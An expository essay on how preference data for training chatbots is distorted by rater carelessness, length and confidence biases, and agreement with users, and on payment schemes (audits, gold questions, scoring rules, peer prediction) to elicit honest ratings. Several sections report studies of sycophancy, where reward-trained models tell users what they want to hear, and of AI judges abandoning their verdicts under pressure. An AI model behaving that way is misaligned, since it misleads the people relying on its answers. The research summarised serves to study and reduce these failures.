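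As a simplified example, suppose 300 raters from one camp and 100 from the other judge two notes. The first note is approved by 95% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller, and the second by 65% of each. If every rater counts equally, the first note wins with 74% approval to 65%. If each camp counts equally, the first note gets only 52.5% and the second wins. Recruiting another thousand supporters from the larger camp would not change that result.

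A manipulator could still vote with the other side for months until the system misclassified her leaning, and then approve her own side's notes. The rule also holds back true statements that one side refuses to accept, and most proposed notes never appear. For a medical chatbot, a collector could use the same formula to favour answers that both emergency doctors and family doctors like. That would limit either group's ability to manipulate the chatbot, but it would also give a low score to a warning that only the emergency doctors recognised as urgent.

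In 2025, X began letting AI programs write Community Notes, but people's ratings still determine which notes are displayed. Researchers from X and several universities proposed training the programs on those ratings, so that they learn to write notes that people with opposing views find helpful. A note makes a narrow claim about one post, and readers can often check it by following its link. Opposing sides have much less to agree on in a chatbot's advice about abortion, and a model trained to satisfy both might learn to say very little.

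## What distorted labels do to the trained model

Raters who rush and raters who use their ratings to promote a view both put wrong labels in the data. Random errors weaken what the trained model learns, but if the errors follow a pattern, the model can learn the opposite of what careful raters think.

### Why more data cures only one kind of error

Recall the doctors who read only 60% of their pairs and flip a coin on the rest, so that answer A wins 74% of the clicks instead of 90%. The reward model turns such a share, p, into a gap between two scores:

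gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

It therefore learns a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. That is less than half the true gap, but A still scores higher.

Suppose 40% of doctors are careless and choose the longer answer 90% of the time, while only 40% of the other, careful doctors prefer it. The longer answer then gets 60% of the clicks (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9). Its score ends up 0.41 above the shorter answer's, when it should have been 0.41 below.

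More comparisons make up for the coin-flipping, although the collector needs about six times as many as with careful doctors to be equally sure that A is better. With doctors who favour length, more comparisons only make the wrong result more certain. The shorter answer might still be ahead by luck after ten comparisons, but it has practically no chance of being ahead after 10,000.

Random errors do some harm too, because they shrink the strongest preferences most. If careful doctors compare two answers with the same alternative, and reject a dangerous one 99% of the time and a mediocre one 90% of the time, the dangerous answer should score 2.4 points lower. If 40% of the doctors choose at random instead, the difference is only 0.3 points.

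The next stage of training magnifies whatever the reward model has learned, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse,

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model writes long answers half the time, and β is 5. If long answers score 0.41 too high, as above, the trained model will write them 88% of the time. With the correct scores it would have written them 12% of the time. A modest lean in the clicks has become a strong habit, and since the derivation already assumes unlimited comparisons, extra data can't prevent it.

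### Swapping people's choices

The coin-flipping model assumes that a rater who pays attention has a preference to report. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this assumption with a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what someone has chosen and checks whether they notice. In the original choice blindness experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

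Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a large public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic. After some of their choices, participants had to explain why on a page that showed only the chosen answer. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

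| What people wrote after a swap | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| That this was not the answer they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

The figure of 91% unnoticed swaps is probably too high. People who described their real choice evidently remembered it, and may have ignored the page or noticed the swap without reporting it. Paid participants have little to gain from reporting what looks like a fault in the website. If answers to a questionnaire at the end are counted, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

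The 21% are harder to explain away. One participant chose between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it was wrong. Many of the pairs were also close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. The experiment suggests that many clicks don't record a settled judgment, and that a fluent written reason is poor evidence of one. It doesn't show that the original clicks were mistaken, and collectors don't normally swap anyone's choices.

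Wu then tested 15 AI models as judges, on 200 pairs each. When Wu calmly and falsely told the models that they had picked the other answer, nine accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Some models relied on their own written reasoning, which was still in the conversation, to reject the claim. When Wu had the models give only a letter as their initial answer, four accepted the claim significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

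Open pressure was far more effective. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. Collectors rarely argue with the AI judges they use, so this matters less for routine labelling than for systems where a judge discusses its verdict with a person or another model. Several of the models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, are also old now.

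### Damage that accuracy doesn't reveal

In the third experiment, Wu swapped between 10% and 50% of HH-RLHF's labels at random and trained reward models on the altered data. Swapping 20% of labels has the same effect as having 40% of raters flip coins. The usual test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of new pairs of answers in which it gives the human-preferred answer the higher score. The table shows the results for the smaller of two reward models.

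| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently than by the model trained on unswapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Accuracy fell so little partly because it ignores the size of the gap between the two answers' scores. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels (33% for the larger model), but a pair still counts as correct if the preferred answer scores only slightly higher. Changes in ranking also partly cancel out. With 30% of labels swapped, the figures imply that about 12% of pairs went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. The test labels contain errors too, so some pairs counted as going from right to wrong actually went from wrong to right, and vice versa.

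To see whether this affects what users get, Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick the best, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. By those scores, that model's own picks were 0.335 points better than a random answer, and the picks of the model trained on 50% swapped labels were no better than random. Yet the scores the second model gave its own picks rose steadily as it chose from more answers. Such scores can't fall as answers are added, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first eight, but a collector watching only those scores would think the selection was working.

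This last result is less alarming than it sounds. Labels contain no information when half of them are swapped, so the failure was certain, and accuracy had already dropped to chance. The judge also had similar preferences to one of the systems it was comparing. The change in rankings at 10% and 30% swapped labels is Wu's better evidence for hidden damage, but even there the larger reward model tolerated about twice as much noise as the smaller one, and commercial reward models are usually larger than both.

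Two of Wu's findings make it harder to separate random errors from patterned ones. The first is that reward models relied more on length as the labels got noisier. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Raters who choose at random have no bias towards long answers, but a model trained on their choices may acquire one, because length is one of the few signals left.

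Second, the location of the errors matters. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model ranked 40% of test pairs differently, compared with 23% when the swaps fell on the clearest pairs. The 40% figure is a worst case, because a rater who guesses on close pairs gets half of them right, and Wu reversed every one.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to correct for errors of this kind during training. Their method estimates the chance of a wrong label separately for each pair, from features that affect how people judge it, rather than assuming the same chance for every label. That should help with close calls, but it can't settle the example at the start of this section. Clicks that favour the longer answer 60% of the time look the same whether careful doctors prefer it or careless ones do, so someone has to find out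 what careful doctors think.

### Length

Raters prefer longer answers in many datasets, but the strength of that preference varies. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, found that raters' scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. In clinical comparisons, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers were systematically longer but no safer.

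Long answers often contain more useful material, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a mistake. To separate the effect of style from that of content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as padding, jargon, lists, vagueness or flattery, while leaving the rest unchanged. On average, these features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). The likely reason is in the model's training data. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, perhaps because the better answers happened to have lists, and the model seems to have learned to reward the list itself.

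Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the preference for length. On a set of medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges ranked an answer 1.31 places higher when it was twice as long. Having people listen to answers instead of reading them may help more. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that listeners were less sensitive to length than people who read the same content, possibly because listeners can't see at a glance how long a recording is.

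### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues also instructed chatbots to answer cautiously or with authority, and asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

| Style of answer | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors of the three and drew the fewest complaints. The researchers knew which hypothesis they were testing, but that could hardly explain an elevenfold difference.

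*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that people working on a joint task with an AI accepted its wrong statements 59% of the time when it made them plainly and 34% when it hedged them. The participants weren't labelling training data, but a rater who is less suspicious of plain statements will tend to reward them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models also preferred direct wrong answers to uncertain ones, and that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed doubt. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to express no doubt even when doubt is warranted.

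### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. In another test, crowd workers chose between a convincing answer that agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot.

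In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since examined whether the agreement that raters reward is inappropriate. They used an AI grader to judge how far each answer sided with the user and whether the user was right. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer sided more with the user, minus the percentage in which it sided less.

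| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual claims that were correct | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or personal claims that were wrong | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the user was right. Arena's voters are the exception, and only they judge replies to their own messages. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly preferred answers that pushed back on wrong moral claims.

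A weak preference can still matter after training. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score replies to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, comparing 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, agreement with the user rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would make it more honest on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

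### What well-motivated raters would still get wrong

Of the raters' biases, the preference for longer answers is the one that incentives explain best. A rater paid per item saves time by treating length as a sign of quality, and paying her for careful work should remove that part of the bias. She may still prefer longer answers because she honestly likes them, or because she has misunderstood what the collector wants. If she has misunderstood, clearer instructions will help more than money.

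Incentives only partly explain why confident answers mislead raters. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to look facts up and paid them £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, so a thorough check would have cut their hourly earnings. Raters passed over 97% of the attention checks, but these only required noticing that an answer belonged to a different question. With better pay for checking, raters would probably have caught more errors. Better pay would not have helped Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers, who had no internet access, or a rater who can't follow the specialist literature and has to judge by tone.

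Pay explains raters' preference for agreeable answers less well than it explains the other distortions, because a rater seldom gains anything by flattering a stranger. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find the agreeable answer kinder, or may share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be strongest where people rate replies to their own questions. Arena's results fit that prediction, though its voters differ from the other raters in many ways. A collector could have someone other than the user rate the replies, but many misconceptions are common enough that the new rater may hold them too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that checks based on agreement between raters don't remove a bias they share. A bonus for accuracy wouldn't help when a rater believes what the user believes, because she already expects to earn it by choosing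 the answer that agrees.

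## Paying for honest answers when some answers can be checked

A doctor who skims the warfarin pair could do better if she tried, so a collector that knows the right answers to some of its items can pay her to try. The cost depends on how often it checks her answers and how well a check separates careful work from careless work.

### What an audit has to threaten

Suppose again that the doctor earns $1 a pair. Skimming a pair saves her four and a half minutes, worth 75 cents at the $10 an hour she makes by reading carefully. An expert re-examines a random 5% of her pairs, and a skimmed pair fails the check 40% of the time. Any one skimmed pair therefore has a 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%, chance of getting her into trouble. Skimming stops being worthwhile only if

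0.02 × penalty > $0.75

so the penalty for each failure has to exceed $37.50, more than she earns from 37 pairs.

A collector can rarely impose a penalty like that. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) points out that crowd platforms let collectors pay workers but not fine them. Withholding the dollar for the failed pair isn't enough, because even if the expert checked every pair, a skimmer would lose an average of 40 cents a pair and save 75 cents' worth of time.

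Removing her from the project is a bigger threat, but she would lose only what she would have earned there above her next-best option. If the project pays $5 an hour more than her other work, she expects to lose $37.50 or more only if she expects at least seven and a half more hours on the project. A contributor who has seen several projects stop without warning may not expect that many.

The collector could instead hold back most of the doctor's pay as a bonus. Say she gets $15 for a batch of 100 pairs, five of them checked, and another $85 if she passes all five checks. If she reads carefully and never fails a check, she earns $100. If she skims, she passes all five only 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so she can expect about $22 in pay, plus $75 worth of saved time. That total of $97 is slightly less than she would earn by reading carefully.

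This assumes that careful doctors never fail a check. If a careful doctor disagrees with the expert on one pair in ten, she passes all five checks only 59% of the time and can expect $65. Skimming is then the better choice by a wide margin, so the scheme works only if the collector checks her on pairs that a careful doctor would almost always get right.

### Choosing gold questions

Gold questions are a cheaper way to check raters than audits, because the collector settles each answer once and can reuse the question for many raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for gold questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The answer has to be certain, because close calls can't separate careful raters from guessers. The question also has to resemble the ordinary ones, or raters will read the gold questions carefully and skim the rest.

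To find such items, they take an existing reward model and pick the pairs with the most confident predictions. On most of the six public datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth. They suggest that experts then review the candidates by hand. They also recommend using a few dozen gold questions, or up to a hundred, because raters can compare notes and learn to recognise a small set.

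If the gold questions are the clearest pairs, however, a rater who skims may get most of them right. If skimmers failed only 10% of the gold questions instead of 40%, the penalty needed in the audit example would rise from $37.50 to $150. A reward model that favours long answers may also select pairs in which the longer answer is better, so a rater who always clicks the longer one would pass. The warfarin pair would make a better gold question, because the right choice is certain but a rater who takes the obvious shortcut would choose the wrong answer.

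Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their selection method on 90 people from Prolific. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold. The task description promised a bonus of half the base payment for passing an attention check. For 45 people, the gold pairs looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified the check and stated which answer to select.

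| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, for people who passed | For people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Stated which answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

People who passed the disguised questions were 11 points more accurate than those who failed, compared with a gap of 7 points for the labelled questions. This suggests that disguised questions are better at identifying careful raters, but with 45 people in each condition and seven pairs each, the 4-point difference could easily be luck.

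The experiment gives much less support to the idea that gold questions make people more careful. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the disguised questions influenced behaviour more, but everyone in the study could earn the bonus. The same gap would appear if some people were better at the task and nobody had changed how they worked. To measure the effect of the money, the researchers would have needed a third group that saw the same gold questions without a bonus.

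### Why workers drift towards the pass mark

A collector with gold results can pay a fixed bonus to every rater above a pass mark, or pay each rater in proportion to the share of gold questions they get right. Suppose the bonus is $20 and the pass mark is 80%. The doctor can reach 85% accuracy with moderate effort or 90% with a lot.

| Gold questions | Chance of passing at 85% accuracy | Chance of passing at 90% | Value of the extra effort with a pass mark | Value with proportional pay |
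|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 96% | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| 100 | 93% | 99.9% | $1.30 | $1.00 |
| 400 | 99.7% | almost 100% | $0.06 | $1.00 |

With 20 questions, luck matters a lot, so a doctor at 85% has good reason to build a safety margin. With 400, the test is so precise that she will almost certainly pass anyway, and working harder earns her 6 cents. She can relax until her accuracy falls close to 80%, where a little less care would start to put the bonus at risk. With more checking, the collector therefore learns more about the doctor's work, but the doctor can also aim more exactly at the minimum.

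The collector can respond by raising the pass mark to just below the quality it wants. Good raters will then sometimes fail through bad luck, so those who dislike risk will want higher pay.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out how much this costs. They compare what the collector gets with what it would get if it could observe effort directly, and ask how fast the shortfall shrinks as the number of checked items, n, grows:

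shortfall with a pass mark ∝ 1/√(I × n × log n)

shortfall with proportional pay ∝ 1/(I × n)

Here *I* measures how much a single check reveals about effort. Under proportional pay, doubling the number of checks halves the shortfall. With a pass mark, a collector that starts with 100 checks needs about 320 to halve the shortfall. Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract shrinks the shortfall faster than proportional pay as checks are added. The golden-questions paper finds the same slow rate for pass marks across a much wider range of tasks, including written answers that a collector scores for quality.

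Economists had earlier concluded the opposite, that pass marks are best and that their shortfall shrinks exponentially. They assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort, such as careful and careless. A few dozen checks easily separate those two, and no worker can choose to put in just enough effort to pass. Effort in rating seems closer to continuous, since a doctor can always read the last paragraph a little faster.

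These rates are for large n and leave out constants. In the table, the pass mark rewards extra effort more than proportional pay does at both 20 and 100 questions. A collector with only a few gold questions per rater may therefore do well with a pass mark, if it varies the mark or doesn't publish its exact value. Proportional pay also gives the collector less control over quality, because each rater decides how much accuracy is worth the effort.

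### Paying for a stated probability

Both kinds of bonus reward the doctor for choosing the answer she thinks more likely to be right. They give her no reason to reveal whether she is 55% or 95% sure, though knowing this would help a collector decide what to check.

A proper scoring rule does. The best-known one is the quadratic rule, which subtracts the squared error from 1. If the doctor reports a probability r that A is the correct answer, she scores 1 − (1 − r)² if it is and 1 − r² if it isn't. When her real belief is p, her expected score is

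p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²]

To find the report that maximises this, take the derivative with respect to r:

2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r = 2(p − r)

The derivative is positive while r is below p and negative once r is above it, so the best report is exactly p. Multiplying out the expected score shows what a false report costs:

expected score = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

A doctor who is 70% sure that A is right expects a payment of 1 − 0.21, or 0.79, if she says 70%. If she says 100%, her expected payment falls by 0.3², to 0.70. The square is essential because a simpler rule, which paid her r when A was right and 1 − r when it was wrong, would reward exaggeration. Under that rule, she would expect 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%.

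However, the quadratic rule penalizes small lies only slightly. Someone who believes 70% but reports 80% loses 0.01 on average, or one cent if a perfect score pays a dollar. People who dislike risk also have a reason to report probabilities closer to 50%, because at 50% they earn the same whichever answer is right.

Economists address the risk problem with the binarized scoring rule, which turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so 0.79 becomes a 79% chance of $8. Because the only outcomes are winning and losing, anyone who prefers to win wants the highest chance of winning, however cautious she is. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) found that people's predictions were closer to the true probabilities with this rule than with the ordinary quadratic one.

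### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou ask for much less than an exact probability. They add an "I'm not sure" button for workers to press whenever their confidence is below a threshold, T. With T at one half and three gold questions, they would tell workers that the reward starts at 10 cents, doubles with every correct gold answer, and drops to zero if any gold answer is wrong. Skipping a question leaves the reward unchanged. A worker who gets all three right earns 80 cents.

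In general, each correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/T, where T is the confidence threshold. If a worker is right with probability p, answering multiplies her expected reward by p/T, so she should answer when p is above T and skip when it is below. On comparisons, the collector would have to set T above one half, because anyone guessing between two answers has a 50% chance of being right. With T at 75%, the reward would start at 34 cents and grow by a third with each correct answer, and a doctor who was 70% sure would skip.

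Shah and Zhou prove that this rule, under which one mistake loses a worker everything, is the only one that meets two conditions. The first is that workers earn most by skipping exactly when they are less than T sure. The second, "no free lunch", is that someone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong gets the minimum payment, here zero.

The proof can be followed with two gold questions. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, whatever happens on the other question:

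T × pay(right) + (1 − T) × pay(wrong) = pay(skipped)

Suppose she got the first question wrong. If she skips the second, all her attempted answers are wrong, so she earns nothing and the right-hand side is zero. Payments can't be negative, so both terms on the left must also be zero, which means she earns nothing even if she gets the second question right. One wrong answer reduces her payment to zero, however many others are correct. Because a wrong answer pays zero, the equation becomes pay(right) = pay(skipped)/T, which is the multiplication rule.

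Double or nothing is a severe rule, which saves money on people who guess. A gentler rule that added up separate rewards for each gold question could also get workers to skip when they should. But on two-option questions with an 80-cent maximum, it would pay a random guesser 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under double or nothing. The collector still has to pay something to a worker who skips every question. Otherwise, a worker who was unsure of every question would guess, since a guess might earn something.

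The rule is risky for honest workers. With 30 gold questions, about the number that Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend, a doctor who was 97% sure of each answer would have a 40% chance of the full reward and a 60% chance of nothing. Shah and Zhou reply that crowd workers do tens or hundreds of tasks a day, each worth a few tens of cents, so their luck evens out. It would not even out for a specialist with one large bonus at stake. The rule works better with a handful of gold questions than with dozens.

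They tried the rule on MTurk with nine tasks, from labelling images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 could skip questions and were paid double or nothing, and 35 could also state how confident they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the collector spent about the same or less. In the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes were also usually more accurate when workers could skip, often with half as many errors or fewer.

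The experiment introduced the skip button and the payment rule together, so it can't separate their effects. The button alone, with ordinary pay, might have removed many of the errors. Shah and Zhou doubted that workers would fully understand the rule in a short task, and expected moderate changes in the payment amounts to make little difference. They thought the theory matters more when people work under a rule long enough to learn how to game it.

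Skipping also skews the training data toward easy cases, because raters mostly skip the hard ones. The collector could pass the skipped items on to specialists rather than train the model only on what remains.

### When showing people the incentives makes them lie

Most of these rules assume that people who understand their incentives will tell the truth. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested that assumption for the binarized rule. They told students in Pittsburgh that a computer would choose between a red urn and a blue urn, and that red had, say, an 8 in 10 chance. Then they asked how likely red was, so a truthful student only had to repeat the number.

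All the students learned that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning $8. Some also saw exactly what each report would earn. The table below shows the figures when the chance of a red urn was 80%. The last column, which combines the two chances, was not on the students' screens.

| Report | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
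| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Saying 70% instead of 80% loses only 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. Many students made this choice, which seems to offer good protection against a blue urn but slightly lowers the overall chance of winning.

| What students knew about the payment rule | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
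|---|---|---|
| The winning chances for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description in words, without the chances | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

When students saw the figures, their false reports leaned towards 50%. One student explained that staying at 50% gave "a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". The calculator removed this lean, but many reports were still false, so difficulty with the arithmetic explains only part of the problem. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports, since cautious students were no more likely to misreport.

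The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men are more confident than women of winning a contest. When participants didn't see the winning chances, women rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well. When participants did see them, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

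Paul Healy and John Kagel of Ohio State University got a different result. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, they report that 96.6% of people correctly answered an easy question whose true probability was 60% when the screen displayed the payoffs of the binarized rule, compared with 92.1% when it didn't. On a coin flip, 84.8% answered correctly with the payoffs displayed and 93.7% without them, so the display may have somewhat reduced accuracy there.

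Healy and Kagel also had people answer in pairs, and studied the chat messages between partners. In 18 of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule, the partners experimented with the payoff calculator or departed from a belief they had stated, but they seldom did so on easy questions. Most wrong answers to hard questions came from confusion. Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that rewarded extreme reports, so the best answer to the 60% question was 100%. Nearly 90% of individuals still said 60%. On easy questions, then, people may tell the truth mainly because it comes naturally, whatever the payment rule.

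Healy and Kagel think the Pittsburgh screens may be responsible for much of the difference. Students there saw the payoffs change as they moved a slider, while the true probability may have been too small on the screen. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the lean towards the middle, so the Pittsburgh finding isn't a calculation error. In a 2024 review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the most popular payment rules for eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports.

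An online experiment by Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon suggests that the quality of people's stated beliefs depends less on whether a payment rule formally rewards honesty than on how hard the task is to understand and whether the pay makes people think. The blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes another comparison, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which elaborate rules didn't always produce better data than simply asking.

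A collector could follow Healy and Kagel's advice to explain the rule in the instructions, tell people that honesty earns the most, and keep the payoffs off the screen where they answer. That may not last on a long project if people can see what their answers earned, as a doctor can from a weekly bonus statement. Danz and colleagues had another group start without the payoff figures but see after each round what their reports had earned. The group's rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

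Asking for less precise answers may be a more durable solution. Danz and colleagues suggest asking which outcome is most likely, or whether a probability is above some cutoff, because the collector can then make a false answer cost the respondent noticeably more. Shah and Zhou's skip button uses this kind of question.

### Paying some writers to mislead

Some researchers pay contributors to argue for wrong answers in order to test debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that people find hard. Two sides argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. The researchers hope that a judge who hears both sides will do better than one working alone, even if one side is trying to deceive her.

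Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried this with people on both sides in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They took long texts and questions from QuALITY, a dataset whose question writers had earned bonuses for questions that hurried readers got wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer to each question. Ten professional writers wrote replies to an earlier study's arguments for each answer. A writer defending the right answer earned 20 cents for every judge who chose it, while a writer defending the wrong answer earned 75 cents for every judge who chose it or declined to decide.

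The researchers set unequal rates to make up for the harder job of defending a wrong answer. If three-quarters of judges chose the right answer, an honest writer would earn an average of 15 cents a judge and a misleading one 19 cents. The researchers wanted strong arguments on both sides and largely got them. On a 10-point scale, they rated replies defending right answers at 7.9 on average and replies defending wrong answers at 7.1. Some writers defending wrong answers took facts out of context or lied.

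The judges' pay depended on their confidence and whether they were right. They moved a slider with seven positions, from certainty about one answer to certainty about the other, with abstaining in the middle. A completely confident judge earned 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. The researchers set the amounts in this coarse scoring rule so that judges would earn most by abstaining unless they were at least about 60% sure of an answer.

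Judges abstained less than the researchers expected. Several said they disliked appearing indecisive or thought the task was to pick a side. The researchers then changed the payments so that abstaining was the best choice for a judge who was less than 75% confident, and reminded judges that abstaining was far better than a wrong answer. The table compares their decisions after reading the replies with those of judges who saw only excerpts and had the same limited time with the text.

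| Abstaining pays best below | Arguments shown | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% confidence | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% confidence | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% confidence | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference in either case. With only 16 judges, a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. Changing the judges' pay made them abstain more, although the reminder may have contributed.

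Parrish and colleagues didn't compare different ways of paying writers, so the result can't be blamed on the bonuses. But the bonuses do determine what a model can learn from the arguments. A model trained to imitate the most successful arguments would learn to persuade, partly from writers whose job was to mislead. A collector could remove every winning argument for a wrong answer before training, but only with an answer key, because winning doesn't show that an argument's answer is right.

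## Paying for honest answers when there is no answer key

Specialists agree that the warfarin patient should go to hospital, but they may disagree about which of two sound explanations of high blood pressure is clearer, or how warm a reply to a frightened patient should be. On such questions the collector wants the doctor's own judgment, so it has no answer key to mark hers against. Paying her to match a colleague leads her to report what she thinks he will say.

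Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules that still compare a rater's answers with her colleagues' but don't reward her for guessing the popular answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 of them and advises against using any when the collector can check the truth. Even a small chance of a check is enough for a proper scoring rule to work.

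These rules give a weaker guarantee than a proper scoring rule, because they make honesty the doctor's best choice only if she expects her colleagues to be honest too. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only her own behaviour. The same rule can have several equilibria, including some in which all the doctors submit answers without reading the material.

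### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a rule called peer prediction. It uses a rater's report to forecast a colleague's report and pays her for the accuracy of the forecast:

pay = S(colleague's report, P(colleague's report | her report))

Here S is a proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic one, and the collector works out the probability from earlier data.

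In the earlier example, 30% of doctors prefer the shorter of two answers. A doctor who prefers the shorter answer thinks there is a 40% chance that a colleague will pick it too. A doctor who prefers the longer answer thinks there is a 26% chance that a colleague will pick the shorter one. With the quadratic rule and a maximum of $1, the payments are as follows.

| Her report | Collector's forecast that her colleague picks the shorter answer | Pay if he does | Pay if he picks the longer one |
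|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 40% | $0.64 | $0.84 |
| Longer | 26% | $0.45 | $0.93 |

A doctor who prefers the shorter answer can expect 76 cents if she says so and 74 cents if she doesn't. If she were paid simply for agreeing with another rater, she could expect 40 cents for reporting honestly and 60 cents for misreporting. Her honest report makes the collector's forecast of the other rater's answer match her own, and a proper scoring rule gives her the highest expected payment when the two match. She doesn't have to calculate any of this herself, but she has to trust that the collector has done so correctly.

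Two cents is a small reward for honesty. Miller and colleagues' method lets the collector raise it by multiplying all the payments by ten and subtracting a fixed sum, but a doctor's pay will then vary ten times as much. The collector also has to know the probabilities, and the doctors have to believe them.

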